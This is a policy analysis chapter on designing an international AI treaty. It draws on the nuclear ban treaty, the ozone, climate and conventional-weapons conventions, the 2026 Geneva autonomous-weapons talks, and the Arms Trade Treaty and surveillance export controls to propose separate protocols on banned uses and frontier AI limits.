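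Defenders of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons don't judge it only by whether nuclear powers sign. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor argues that every non-nuclear state that joins, or merely stops opposing the treaty, adds to the political pressure for disarmament. A state that joins also promises never to build nuclear weapons or rely on another country's for protection. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, supporters also argue that the treaty closes a legal gap, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not expressly outlaw nuclear weapons, and that it can make these weapons less important in world politics. Opponents reply that it is divisive and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

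The Monitor adds that the number of parties has grown much as it did for the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the same age, though it remains lower. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom supported both of those treaties from the start, and neither could enter into force without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also a package in which non-nuclear states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Nearly every country eventually joined it.

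The nuclear prohibition treaty is a fair test for AI of whether worldwide support can bring in the states that possess a dangerous technology. So far, that support has not brought in the nuclear powers. The treaty is weaker evidence on whether a rights clause would drive such states away, because the nuclear powers object to giving up their weapons and would refuse a narrow ban too. Narrow deals between the great powers can also fail. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, as allAfrica notes.

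The defenders' argument about norms applies better to use bans than to catastrophic-risk prohibitions, because a ban on mass surveillance protects people in the countries that join even if other countries take decades to follow.

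## A framework convention with separate protocols

States that want only one of the two kinds of prohibition could still join the same framework convention if each kind had its own protocol. Diplomats have used framework conventions this way for decades, with mixed results.

### How the design works

Negotiators first write the parent text, which states the aims, defines common terms and sets general duties such as sharing information. It also creates common institutions, usually a *conference of the parties*, where every member state has a seat, and a secretariat, whose permanent staff organise meetings and collect reports. The parent text rarely forbids anything specific, so governments can ratify it without giving up much.

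States then negotiate protocols, each with its own condition for entry into force. Normally a state must belong to the parent convention before it can join a protocol, and only the parties to a protocol take decisions about it.

Lists and numbers go into annexes. A change to the main text usually needs ratification and binds only the states that ratify it, but an annex can change faster. Under the ozone convention of 1985, for example, an amended annex binds every party that doesn't object within six months.

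### Ozone, climate and conventional weapons

The table compares three framework conventions. The third, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has five protocols, each about one kind of weapon. The table uses its protocol on blinding lasers.

| | Ozone | Climate | Conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent adopted | March 1985 | May 1992 | October 1980 |
| Parent in force | September 1988 | March 1994 | December 1983 |
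| Protocol adopted | Montreal, September 1987 | Kyoto, December 1997 | Blinding lasers, October 1995 |
| Protocol in force | January 1989 | February 2005 | July 1998 |
| Condition for the protocol's entry into force | 11 parties with two-thirds of world consumption | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's CO₂ emissions | 20 states |
| Protocols a state must accept on joining the parent | None | None | At least two |
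| How parties tighten a limit | A two-thirds vote can bind all parties | Amendment, then ratification | Consensus, then ratification |

The ozone convention set no limits on CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. Two months after its adoption, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, adopted two and a half years after the convention, required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

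Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. In a 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted that the United States expected the benefits of cutting CFCs to exceed the costs even if it acted alone. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could no longer trade the chemicals with its parties. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay.

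The Montreal Protocol's voting rule also helped. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the change binds even the parties that voted against it. The parties have always agreed without a vote, perhaps because they all knew that one was possible. By 1992 they had gone from a plan to halve CFCs to one that would end their use in industrialised countries by 1996.

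Cutting greenhouse gases was much harder because nearly every part of an economy produces them. Kyoto set limits only for industrialised countries, and the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that did so. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by countries that produced at least 55% of the industrialised group's emissions. The United States, which produced 36.1%, refused to ratify. Russia produced 17.4% and the remaining countries accounted for only 46.5%, so the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004.

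The climate convention also left its voting rules for the parties to settle later. They never agreed on a rule for substantive decisions, so they still decide by consensus. In 2012 the parties adopted new limits under Kyoto for the years up to 2020. These limits needed ratification by enough countries and did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

The CCW's two-protocol minimum is fairly easy to meet because hardly any army wanted the weapons its first protocol bans, which injure people with fragments invisible to X-rays. The United States accepted that protocol and the one on mines and booby traps when it joined in 1995, but it did not accept the ones on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers until 2009.

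The parties to the CCW agreed fairly quickly to ban blinding lasers, before any army depended on them. They had much less success with landmines and cluster munitions, which armies already used, and willing states eventually wrote separate treaties outside the CCW in 1997 and 2008.

Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that it has only a few producers, and the states that control the chip trade can put pressure on countries that stay out of a treaty. It resembles weapons in that armies want the most capable models, and no company can offer a safe substitute for superintelligence as DuPont could for CFCs.

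### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

The most recent test of this design on AI was at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The test concerned autonomous weapons, which identify and attack targets without human intervention.

An expert group had already agreed on a set of elements for a possible text in September. They include limits on the area and duration of an operation, and a statement that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the elements mostly restate general principles, because the experts could not agree on actual prohibitions. The conference had to decide what to do with them. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) compares the main proposals with the result:

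| Proposal | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

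*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the draft by the committee chair, Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, as a later alternative to the seven countries' plan. The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding text more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.

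*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty and is impatient with the CCW, but other reports confirm the main points. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority supported Schialer's timetable early in the week, but by Thursday evening every operative part of it was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

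On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW is itself a framework convention. Over the following hours, the states that wanted a treaty accepted first an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably become a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption that it would become one. By two in the morning they were asking only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three.

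Under the conference's final document, the expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days in 2027, report to the parties that November, and finish in 2028. The states failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference.

The result still goes a little further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument and not the instrument itself. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

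### Who objected, and how many wanted binding rules

Every detailed account names Russia as an objector. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. According to Jurist, Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, says that some countries objected to the word "negotiate" but does not name them.

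The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). But diplomats told the Guardian that US delegates were looking for a compromise while Russia was stalling in bad faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

The position of several American allies is less clear. The same summary of the Guardian's report says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises an earlier Guardian report, includes France and Germany among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. Perhaps France and Germany wanted negotiations without committing to a binding result, but neither summary confirms this. China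 was reportedly open to a new protocol.

About 100 states supported binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from the middle of the conference, and Jurist explains that it includes states merely "open to" negotiating a binding instrument. Figures in news reports range from nearly 100 to more than 100, though journalists may have relied on the campaign's count. Support had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, and more than 70 were ready a year later.

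A larger group of 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October for a resolution encouraging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained. The vote is not a measure of support for a binding treaty, because voting for a resolution commits a country to little and some of the 163 are not parties to the CCW.

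If all 98 states on the campaign's list are parties to the CCW, they make up 77% of its 128 members. A mandate to negotiate could therefore have passed under a two-thirds rule, which would have required 86 votes, or a three-quarters rule, which would have required 96. The CCW's consensus rule blocked the mandate before anyone had drafted a prohibition.

But a vote would not have made Russia or the United States join the protocol. 日本時事新聞 argues that if Russia, the United States, China and North Korea stayed out, the protocol would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. This is a strong argument for consensus on autonomous weapons and frontier AI, but a much weaker one on social scoring.

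### An AI convention with two protocols

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Duncan Cass-Beggs and three colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a parent convention on AI's global benefits and risks. Protocols would contain the specific commitments, so that states could act quickly on the most urgent problems. The proposal could accommodate both use bans and limits on frontier AI, though it does not pair them itself.

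The parent convention would define neutral terms such as "developer" and "incident". Every party would report serious AI incidents, whether an escaped agent or a series of wrongful arrests, and receive warnings from the others. The parent would have no exemption for defence or national security, because an exemption in the parent would apply to both protocols. Parties could withhold classified details of an incident but would still have to send the warning.

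Protocol A would ban uses such as social scoring and mass surveillance. Protocol B would ban superintelligence, limit the training of frontier models and forbid the release of systems with listed capabilities.

| | Protocol A: banned uses | Protocol B: frontier systems |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 20 ratifications | 20 ratifications, including states that host 90% of the world's frontier computing |
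| Voting | Two-thirds can add a banned use, which binds only the parties that accept it | Limits tighten every year; keeping or loosening them needs two-thirds of parties, including hosts of 90% of the parties' computing |
| Security clause | Narrow exemption for approved intelligence operations | No exemption for defence or research; protection for secrets during inspections |

Protocol A can enter into force with any 20 states, because use bans work without the others, but Protocol B needs every major developer. Suppose one country hosts 70% of frontier computing and a second hosts 15%. If the ratifying states had to host two-thirds of that computing, a threshold modeled on the Montreal Protocol's, Protocol B could start without the second country. A 90% threshold would require both, since without the second country all the other states together host only 85%. But either country could then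 block the protocol, as Russia could with Kyoto.

**Voting.** Protocol A can let states refuse a new use ban, because one party's refusal does little harm to the others. A majority can therefore add a ban without driving the minority out of the protocol. Protocol B can't allow refusals, because a single laboratory with a looser limit could undo everyone else's restraint. Each of the two large hosts would have a veto over any decision to keep the limits where they are or loosen them, and probably neither would join without one. Because the limits tighten by default, a veto could not keep them loose.

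Protocol A has to give intelligence services some exemption to attract the governments that run them. The exemption could require an independent judge to approve each operation for a limited time and a limited group of people, so watching a whole population would remain illegal, even for a spy agency. Ordinary police would get no exemption. Protocol B has to cover military laboratories, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but it could let inspectors check a military site without seeing the finished model or its tasks.

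The voting rules should be written into the treaties themselves. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators did this, but the parties to the climate convention have still not adopted a voting rule after three decades.

Under the ozone and climate conventions, a state that leaves the parent convention also leaves every protocol. An AI convention should not copy this rule, because a government could then escape the surveillance ban by withdrawing from the parent convention. A state should have to remain in the parent convention for as long as either protocol binds it.

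### Objections from scholars

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to show that a central regime can save effort and carry more political weight, but can also be slow and brittle, and may have to weaken its rules to attract more members. They thought a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but warned that being stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. The use of AI in housing offices and its development in frontier laboratories probably do not form a coherent set. Separate protocols reduce this problem because a bad rule in one need not affect the other, although a bad rule in the framework convention would still affect both.

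Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance* (2024), preferred to strengthen and coordinate existing institutions because rivalry between the great powers makes a new central body unlikely to succeed. On this view, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the Geneva talks could each continue with their own subjects, which would avoid years of arguing about a parent text. But none of these bodies has a mandate to limit the training of frontier models, so states would still need a new agreement for that.

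Many framework conventions begin with weak duties to attract as many states as possible, in the hope that membership will make them willing to accept stricter ones later. George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom found little support for this hope in their study of environmental agreements, *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000). Downs and Barsoom had argued with David Rocke in 1998 that a small group of committed states can often achieve more by agreeing on strict rules first and admitting others later. Protocol A could follow that advice, but Protocol B could do so only if the committed group included the states able to build superintelligence.

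### How it could fail

Governments might adopt the parent convention and never write the protocols. The ozone convention was nearly empty too, but the conference that adopted it also called for negotiations on a CFC protocol, aiming to adopt one in 1987. The CCW's approach was safer because it opened for signature with three protocols already attached. An AI convention could do the same, and its text could also delay its entry into force until at least one protocol had enough ratifications.

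States could still choose only the protocol that restricts them least. A country with no frontier laboratories could ratify Protocol B and give up nothing, while a government with large laboratories and no interest in scoring its citizens might join only Protocol A. Requiring states to join a minimum number of protocols doesn't solve this problem. With two protocols, a minimum of one allows this choice, and a minimum of two makes the convention a single package again. If there were more protocols, states could more easily meet the minimum by joining undemanding ones, as the CCW's first protocol allowed.

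The parties to Protocol B could discourage some states from staying out by selling AI chips only to one another, much as Montreal's parties restricted trade in CFCs. Protocol A offers no comparable advantage unless the parties also tie chip sales to the surveillance ban. Letting states choose which protocols to join also gives up the bargains that a single package makes possible. Protocol A would therefore attract mostly governments that already dislike social scoring and mass surveillance, although it could still stop their successors from introducing these practices.

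Delay may be the most serious danger for Protocol B. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW held its first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up the expert group. If the group recommends a protocol in 2028 and states ratify it as quickly as they ratified the one on blinding lasers, it will enter into force in about 2031, seventeen years after the first meeting.

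The ozone protocol entered into force about three years and nine months after its parent convention was adopted, and the climate protocol took twelve years and nine months. If the computation needed to train a dangerous model fell to a third each year, as in the earlier example, it would drop by a factor of about 60 on the ozone timetable and more than a million on the climate timetable. A steady fall over nearly thirteen years is only an assumption, but by then ordinary computers might be able to train dangerous models, which would make a compute threshold useless.

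States could save some of this time by applying Protocol B *provisionally*, meaning before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this, and governments applied the main world trade agreement, the GATT, provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The United States and China could start inspecting each other's data centres while their legislatures considered the text. But a state can usually end provisional application just by announcing that it doesn't intend to ratify.

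### Whether this is still one instrument

Protocols A and B would be separate treaties in law, with different parties, withdrawal terms and security clauses, and probably separate supervisory bodies. A state could break one and remain in good standing under the other. A government could also get the training limit without accepting the surveillance ban, so this design would not suit anyone who wants a combined instrument in order to tie the two together.

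The parent convention would still be useful to states that join it. A country that has no frontier laboratories and ratifies only Protocol A would hear about an escaped AI agent through the common reporting system, and its diplomats could question the developers' governments at the annual conference. If it later wanted to join Protocol B, it would already have accepted the common definitions and sent staff to the meetings. Parties to two unconnected treaties could also share reports, but they would have to negotiate and maintain a separate agreement to do so.

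But common institutions could also let a dispute over one protocol disrupt the other. All parties to the parent convention, including those that reject one of the protocols, decide its budget, agenda and rules. If these decisions required consensus, a government angry about criticism of its surveillance cameras could hold up the agenda for talks on frontier AI, as Russia held up the CCW's agenda in Geneva. The parent convention therefore needs majority voting on procedure and money, even if the protocols keep stricter rules for changing their prohibitions.

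## Human rights tests inside security treaties: arms transfers and surveillance exports

Some security agreements already contain a human rights test. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires governments to consider human rights before they approve arms exports, and several export control systems do something similar for spyware and other surveillance tools. So states will accept rights criteria in a security agreement, and even China has joined the arms treaty. But the criteria apply only to exports, and each government decides for itself whether an export meets them.

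### What the Arms Trade Treaty forbids

The Arms Trade Treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, from warships and battle tanks to small arms, as well as ammunition and parts. Its text (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Arms Trade Treaty*, 2015) sets out two stages for deciding whether to allow an export.

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty prohibits some transfers absolutely, with no exception for commercial or security interests. A party must not authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or violate its obligations under other treaties. It must also refuse if it knows at the time that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes.

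Article 7 applies to exports that Article 6 doesn't prohibit. The exporting state must assess whether the arms "would contribute to or undermine peace and security", and whether anyone could use them to commit or facilitate terrorist offences, organised crime, or serious violations of human rights law or the laws of war. Then it considers ways to reduce these risks, such as a joint programme with the buyer. It must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" of any of these harms remains.

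The treaty doesn't define "overriding", and parties read it differently. In declarations published in the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty*, the official record of who has joined, Switzerland and Liechtenstein say they would refuse an export if harm is more likely than not. New Zealand would refuse if there is a "substantial risk", which could be well below 50%. A government could also read "overriding" as allowing a sale whose benefits for peace and security outweigh the danger to civilians.

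### One application, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell 20 attack helicopters to a government that is fighting rebels in its southern provinces. The government says it needs them to guard its northern border, but last year its air force bombed two village markets in the south.

The Arms Trade Treaty covers attack helicopters, so the licensing office starts with Article 6. No embargo or other treaty forbids the sale, so the difficult question is whether the exporting state *knows* that the buyer would use the helicopters in war crimes. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigned for the treaty, says in its guidance that officials need to assess risks at this stage too, and must collect the relevant information reasonably available to the whole state, which may include UN investigations. Switzerland reads "knowledge" as reliable information that gives substantial grounds for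 believing the weapons would be used in such crimes. The sale would probably be prohibited if the helicopters were going to the squadron that bombed the markets and the attacks were continuing.

Suppose the helicopters are going to a different squadron. The office moves on to Article 7 and puts the chance of serious violations at 60%, though the treaty does not require a number. The buyer then agrees to keep the helicopters in the north and admit observers, so the office lowers its estimate to 30%. Switzerland could now approve the sale, but New Zealand might still refuse it. A government that valued the buyer as an ally could approve the sale even at 60% if it thought the treaty allowed it to weigh the risk against the benefits.

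If the buyer moves the helicopters south a year after delivery, and more are awaiting shipment under the same licence, the exporter is only "encouraged" to reassess the licence under Article 7(7) of the Arms Trade Treaty.

### Where the largest exporters stand

Negotiators first tried to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions. China, Russia and India abstained, according to MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty with 23 abstentions* (2013). India objected that the treaty favoured exporting states over importing ones.

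The treaty entered into force in December 2014. In August 2026 it had 118 parties and 25 further signatories, according to *Status of Participation*, a presentation by the head of its secretariat (Solmirano, 2026). The table compares the official record with export shares from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026).

| Exporter | Share of major arms exports, 2021–25 | Position on the treaty |
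|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | Signed in 2013; said in 2019 that it would not become a party |
| France | 9.8% | Party |
| Russia | 6.8% | Never signed |
| Germany | 5.7% | Party |
| China | 5.6% | Party since 2020 |
| Italy | 5.1% | Party |
| Israel | 4.4% | Signed in 2014; has not ratified |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | Party |
| South Korea | 3.0% | Party |
| Spain | 2.3% | Party |

The three non-parties in the table account for about 53% of the world's exports of major arms. Participation looks broader in Wilton Park's *Universalisation* (2026), which reports that 86% of the top 50 exporters are parties or signatories. But that figure gives every exporter equal weight and includes the United States, which has told the UN that its signature creates no legal obligations.

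China's membership of the Arms Trade Treaty matters for a combined AI treaty because it shows that a government with a poor human rights record can accept a rights test in a security treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty leaves China to judge its own exports and requires nothing of its police at home. *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Bromund and Mosley, 2023) argues that China joined to win applause and never intended to change its behaviour. The paper was written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the treaty. China's motives are hard to prove, but the treaty has no inspectors who could show that the paper is wrong.

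### The same aircraft parts in two courts

The best-documented test of the treaty concerns parts for the F-35, a combat aircraft that Israel has used in Gaza. Britain and the Netherlands, both parties to the treaty, supplied parts, and their courts reached different results.

In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 licences for military exports to Israel after concluding that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war and that there was a clear risk of serious violations. But it let companies continue supplying F-35 parts to a global pool from which Israel draws spares. In the Court of Appeal case *Al-Haq v SSBT* (2025), the government defended this exception by citing the Defence Secretary's advice that Britain could not cut off Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme, and that even a brief disruption would have a "profound impact on international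 peace and security" and undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO. As the court summarised the government's case, these reasons would outweigh the risk of violations, however large.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, argued that the F-35 exports violated the Arms Trade Treaty. In June 2025 the High Court declined to rule on the claim because Parliament had not made the treaty part of British law. The government's licensing criteria require compliance with the treaty, but the judges found that the minister had made the F-35 decision outside those criteria. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November. GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, from lawyers who supported the case, calls the result an accountability gap.

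Britain has since become stricter about other exports and has now suspended or refused more than 80 licences (Prinsley, 2026, *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel*), though F-35 parts remain largely exempt (Eichner, 2026, *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens*). Yet the value of British arms exports to Israel reached a monthly record in June 2025, nine months after the suspension, according to customs data cited by TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster.

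The Dutch minister approved exports of F-35 parts under a permanent licence in 2016. After the war in Gaza began, the minister reviewed the licence and left it in place. The Government of the Netherlands' *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts* (2024) defended the exports on much the same grounds as the British, arguing that the Netherlands had to remain a reliable partner in the F-35 project and that Israel needed the aircraft against threats from Iran, Yemen, Syria and Lebanon.

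Three civil society groups sued, and in February 2024 an appeal court ordered the Dutch government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) held that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk themselves. But it held that the treaty's criteria are part of the Dutch legal system, and gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence using the "clear risk" test. The ministers then kept the ban for another six months, according to The Brussels Times' *Netherlands puts sale of F-35 parts to Israel on hold*.

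The Supreme Court also held that the treaty does not oblige a government to reassess a licence when circumstances change (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The claimants' case would have been much weaker if the minister had never reviewed the 2016 licence.

The Dutch ban may have had little effect on Israel's air force, since a buyer refused by one exporter can still get the parts from another. *Crucial victory*, by PAX, one of the claimants, says only that no Dutch parts have gone *directly* to Israel since February 2024. JNS's *Dutch court orders government to reconsider F-35 parts ban on Israel* reports that government lawyers had argued a ban would achieve little because the United States would supply the parts anyway.

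Germany, also a party, approved military exports to Israel worth €326.5 million in 2023, €163.8 million in 2024, €201.6 million in 2025 and €799.3 million in the first half of 2026. Forensis' *German Arms Exports to Israel* (2026) compiled these figures from official data. Forensis campaigns against the exports, and the value of a licence doesn't show how the buyer will use the equipment. But the figures show that the treaty leaves room for a party to expand sales to a state whose conduct another party considers a clear risk.

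### What studies can show

Researchers know more about parties' laws than about the shipments those parties have refused. GCSP's *Prohibitions and Export Assessment* (2019) compares how states put Articles 6 and 7 into national law but does not examine actual decisions. A 2021 review of the treaty's first six years by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, draws on a survey of states and other data, and credits the treaty with increasing transparency and cooperation. Neither study shows how many weapons the treaty has kept from abusive governments.

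The treaty's effect on arms sales is hard to measure. Companies may not apply for a licence they expect to be refused, so the treaty could prevent sales without leaving any record. States that already avoided abusive buyers may also have been more willing to join. Public records are incomplete. According to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), by August 2026 the parties had submitted 94 of the 116 initial reports due on their export control systems, and had kept 23 of those private. Governments may also leave commercially sensitive or national security information out of their annual reports.

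In a 2015 book, the political scientist Jennifer Erickson argued that major arms exporters supported earlier export rules largely to protect their international reputations. She found little sign that their commitments had changed whom they armed.

### Controls on surveillance exports

The Arms Trade Treaty does not cover surveillance technology. The main international controls on it come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 member states. Its members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government decides which exports to license. The United States, Russia, India and most European countries are members. China and Israel are not, though Israel follows the lists.

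In 2012 the members listed equipment for intercepting mobile phone calls. In 2013, after reports that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to repressive governments in the Middle East and North Africa, they added systems for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale and for operating *intrusion software*, which secretly takes data from a phone or computer. Security researchers complained that the wording could stop them from sharing information about software flaws across borders, and the members added exceptions in 2017.

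The Wassenaar Arrangement's stated purpose is international security and stability, and it does not require members to refuse an export on human rights grounds. It lists the items that need a licence, and any human rights test has to come from national or European law.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation contains such a test. It requires licences for listed items, but Article 5 also covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities warn it that an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the exporter's own checks show such a purpose, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The clause is similar to the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the buyer's purpose can bring an item under control before anyone adds it to the list.

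The clause has gaps. It covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, which would seem to exclude a camera on a police station. Under the European Commission's October 2024 guidelines, some face recognition software can qualify, but only after a case-by-case examination. The clause also relies on companies to investigate their own customers. An EU country must consult another EU country that has refused an essentially identical export, but it may still approve the sale.

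Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a French company had supplied face recognition equipment to police in Shanghai in 2015, when such equipment needed no EU export licence. Governments also rarely refused licences for surveillance items that did need one. In 2017 journalists led by the Dutch news site De Correspondent asked EU governments about surveillance exports since 2014. Those that answered had approved 317 applications and refused 14, or about 4%. Several governments did not disclose their figures. Companies may avoid applying when they expect a refusal, so the low rate doesn't prove that officials were careless. The 2021 regulation requires the Commission to publish the number of surveillance applications, their destinations and the decisions.

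The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched a third scheme, the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, in December 2021. Its code of conduct, published in March 2023 with the support of about 25 states, calls for governments to consider human rights when they license dual-use technology and to share information about risks. The code is a political commitment with no legal force, and it creates no common list of forbidden buyers.

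### Why states regulate transfers and not use

Authorities can question an export before it goes ahead. The seller has to name the product, the buyer and usually the final user, and a licensing office can withhold permission until it is satisfied. Customs officers can also stop a shipment at the border. But a police force doesn't have to ask anyone for permission to turn on a system it already owns.

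Governments also find the test easier to accept because it concerns the recipient's conduct, not their own. The Arms Trade Treaty's preamble reaffirms each state's right to regulate weapons "exclusively within its territory". A government can therefore refuse to supply rifles to a foreign police force and still issue the same rifles to its own police.

Export licensing does not cover the use of spyware inside the exporting country. In Greece, for example, researchers found a spyware program called Predator on a journalist's phone. The government denied using Predator, but later confirmed, in 2022, that it had licensed the program's export to Madagascar.

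In a combined AI treaty, a human rights test for exports would be easier to negotiate than a ban on mass surveillance, but it could not replace one.

### An export test for AI

Parts of such a test have already existed. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations, including Xinjiang police bodies and the camera maker Hikvision, because of their role in repression. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the *weights* of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

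A treaty could address both concerns in one licensing procedure. As in Article 6, it would first prohibit any export that the government knows will serve a banned surveillance programme or a banned training run. Officials would then assess the remaining applications for both human rights risks and catastrophic risks, as under Article 7.

| Export | Rights test | Catastrophic-risk test |
|---|---|---|
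| AI chips | Will the buyer use them for banned surveillance? | Could the buyer exceed the training limit? |
| Model weights | Could security services use the model for repression? | Does the model have a forbidden capability, and could somebody steal it? |
| Surveillance systems | How many people will the system identify, and who supervises it? | Usually not relevant |

Suppose a foreign telephone company orders 5,000 chips for a national data centre that will also serve the police. At the speed assumed for the earlier cluster of 16,000 chips, these chips would reach the training limit in MIRI's draft in less than six days. The office could require inspections and slow connections between the chips before approving the sale. Refusing the chips would do much less to protect rights, because the face-matching programme worked out earlier needs so few of them. If the police were also buying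 cameras and matching software abroad, the office would do better to apply the rights test to those.

The F-35 cases suggest changing the wording of Article 7. A substantial risk of either kind should be enough for refusal, and officials should not be able to weigh one against the other. Otherwise, a government might approve a surveillance system for a country because that country was helping to enforce the training limit. Exporters should also be required to reassess licences when they receive new information, and parties should let their courts review whether officials applied the test. These changes would make the treaty harder to evade, but governments would be more reluctant to join it. The Arms Trade Treaty has 118 parties, probably in part because its wording is vague.

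Model weights are the hardest export to control after a licence is granted. An exporter can stop sending spare parts for an aircraft, but a buyer with a copy of a model needs nothing more from the seller, so nearly all the protection has to come before the first delivery.

### What an export test would miss

Export rules would matter more in countries that buy complete surveillance systems from abroad than in countries that can build their own. In Xinjiang, a Chinese state-owned defence company supplied the police platform. A country with its own cameras, programmers and chips can watch its whole population without importing a finished system. Withholding parts could slow it down, but only until domestic companies learned to make them.

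Export licensing would also miss openly published weights. It relies on a seller and a buyer, but anyone in any country can download a model from a public website without applying for permission. Wassenaar's controls exempt software in the public domain, and the American rule of January 2025 exempted published weights. A treaty could treat publication as an export to everybody and require a licence. That would effectively forbid publishing any model too dangerous for the least trustworthy recipient, which looks more like a catastrophic-risk prohibition than a trade rule. It also would not affect copies people already have.

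A company can also avoid the test by renting chips in a foreign data centre and training a model there over the internet, because no hardware crosses a border. The treaty would have to define remote access as a transfer and make data centres check their customers. Smuggled chips would escape the test as well.

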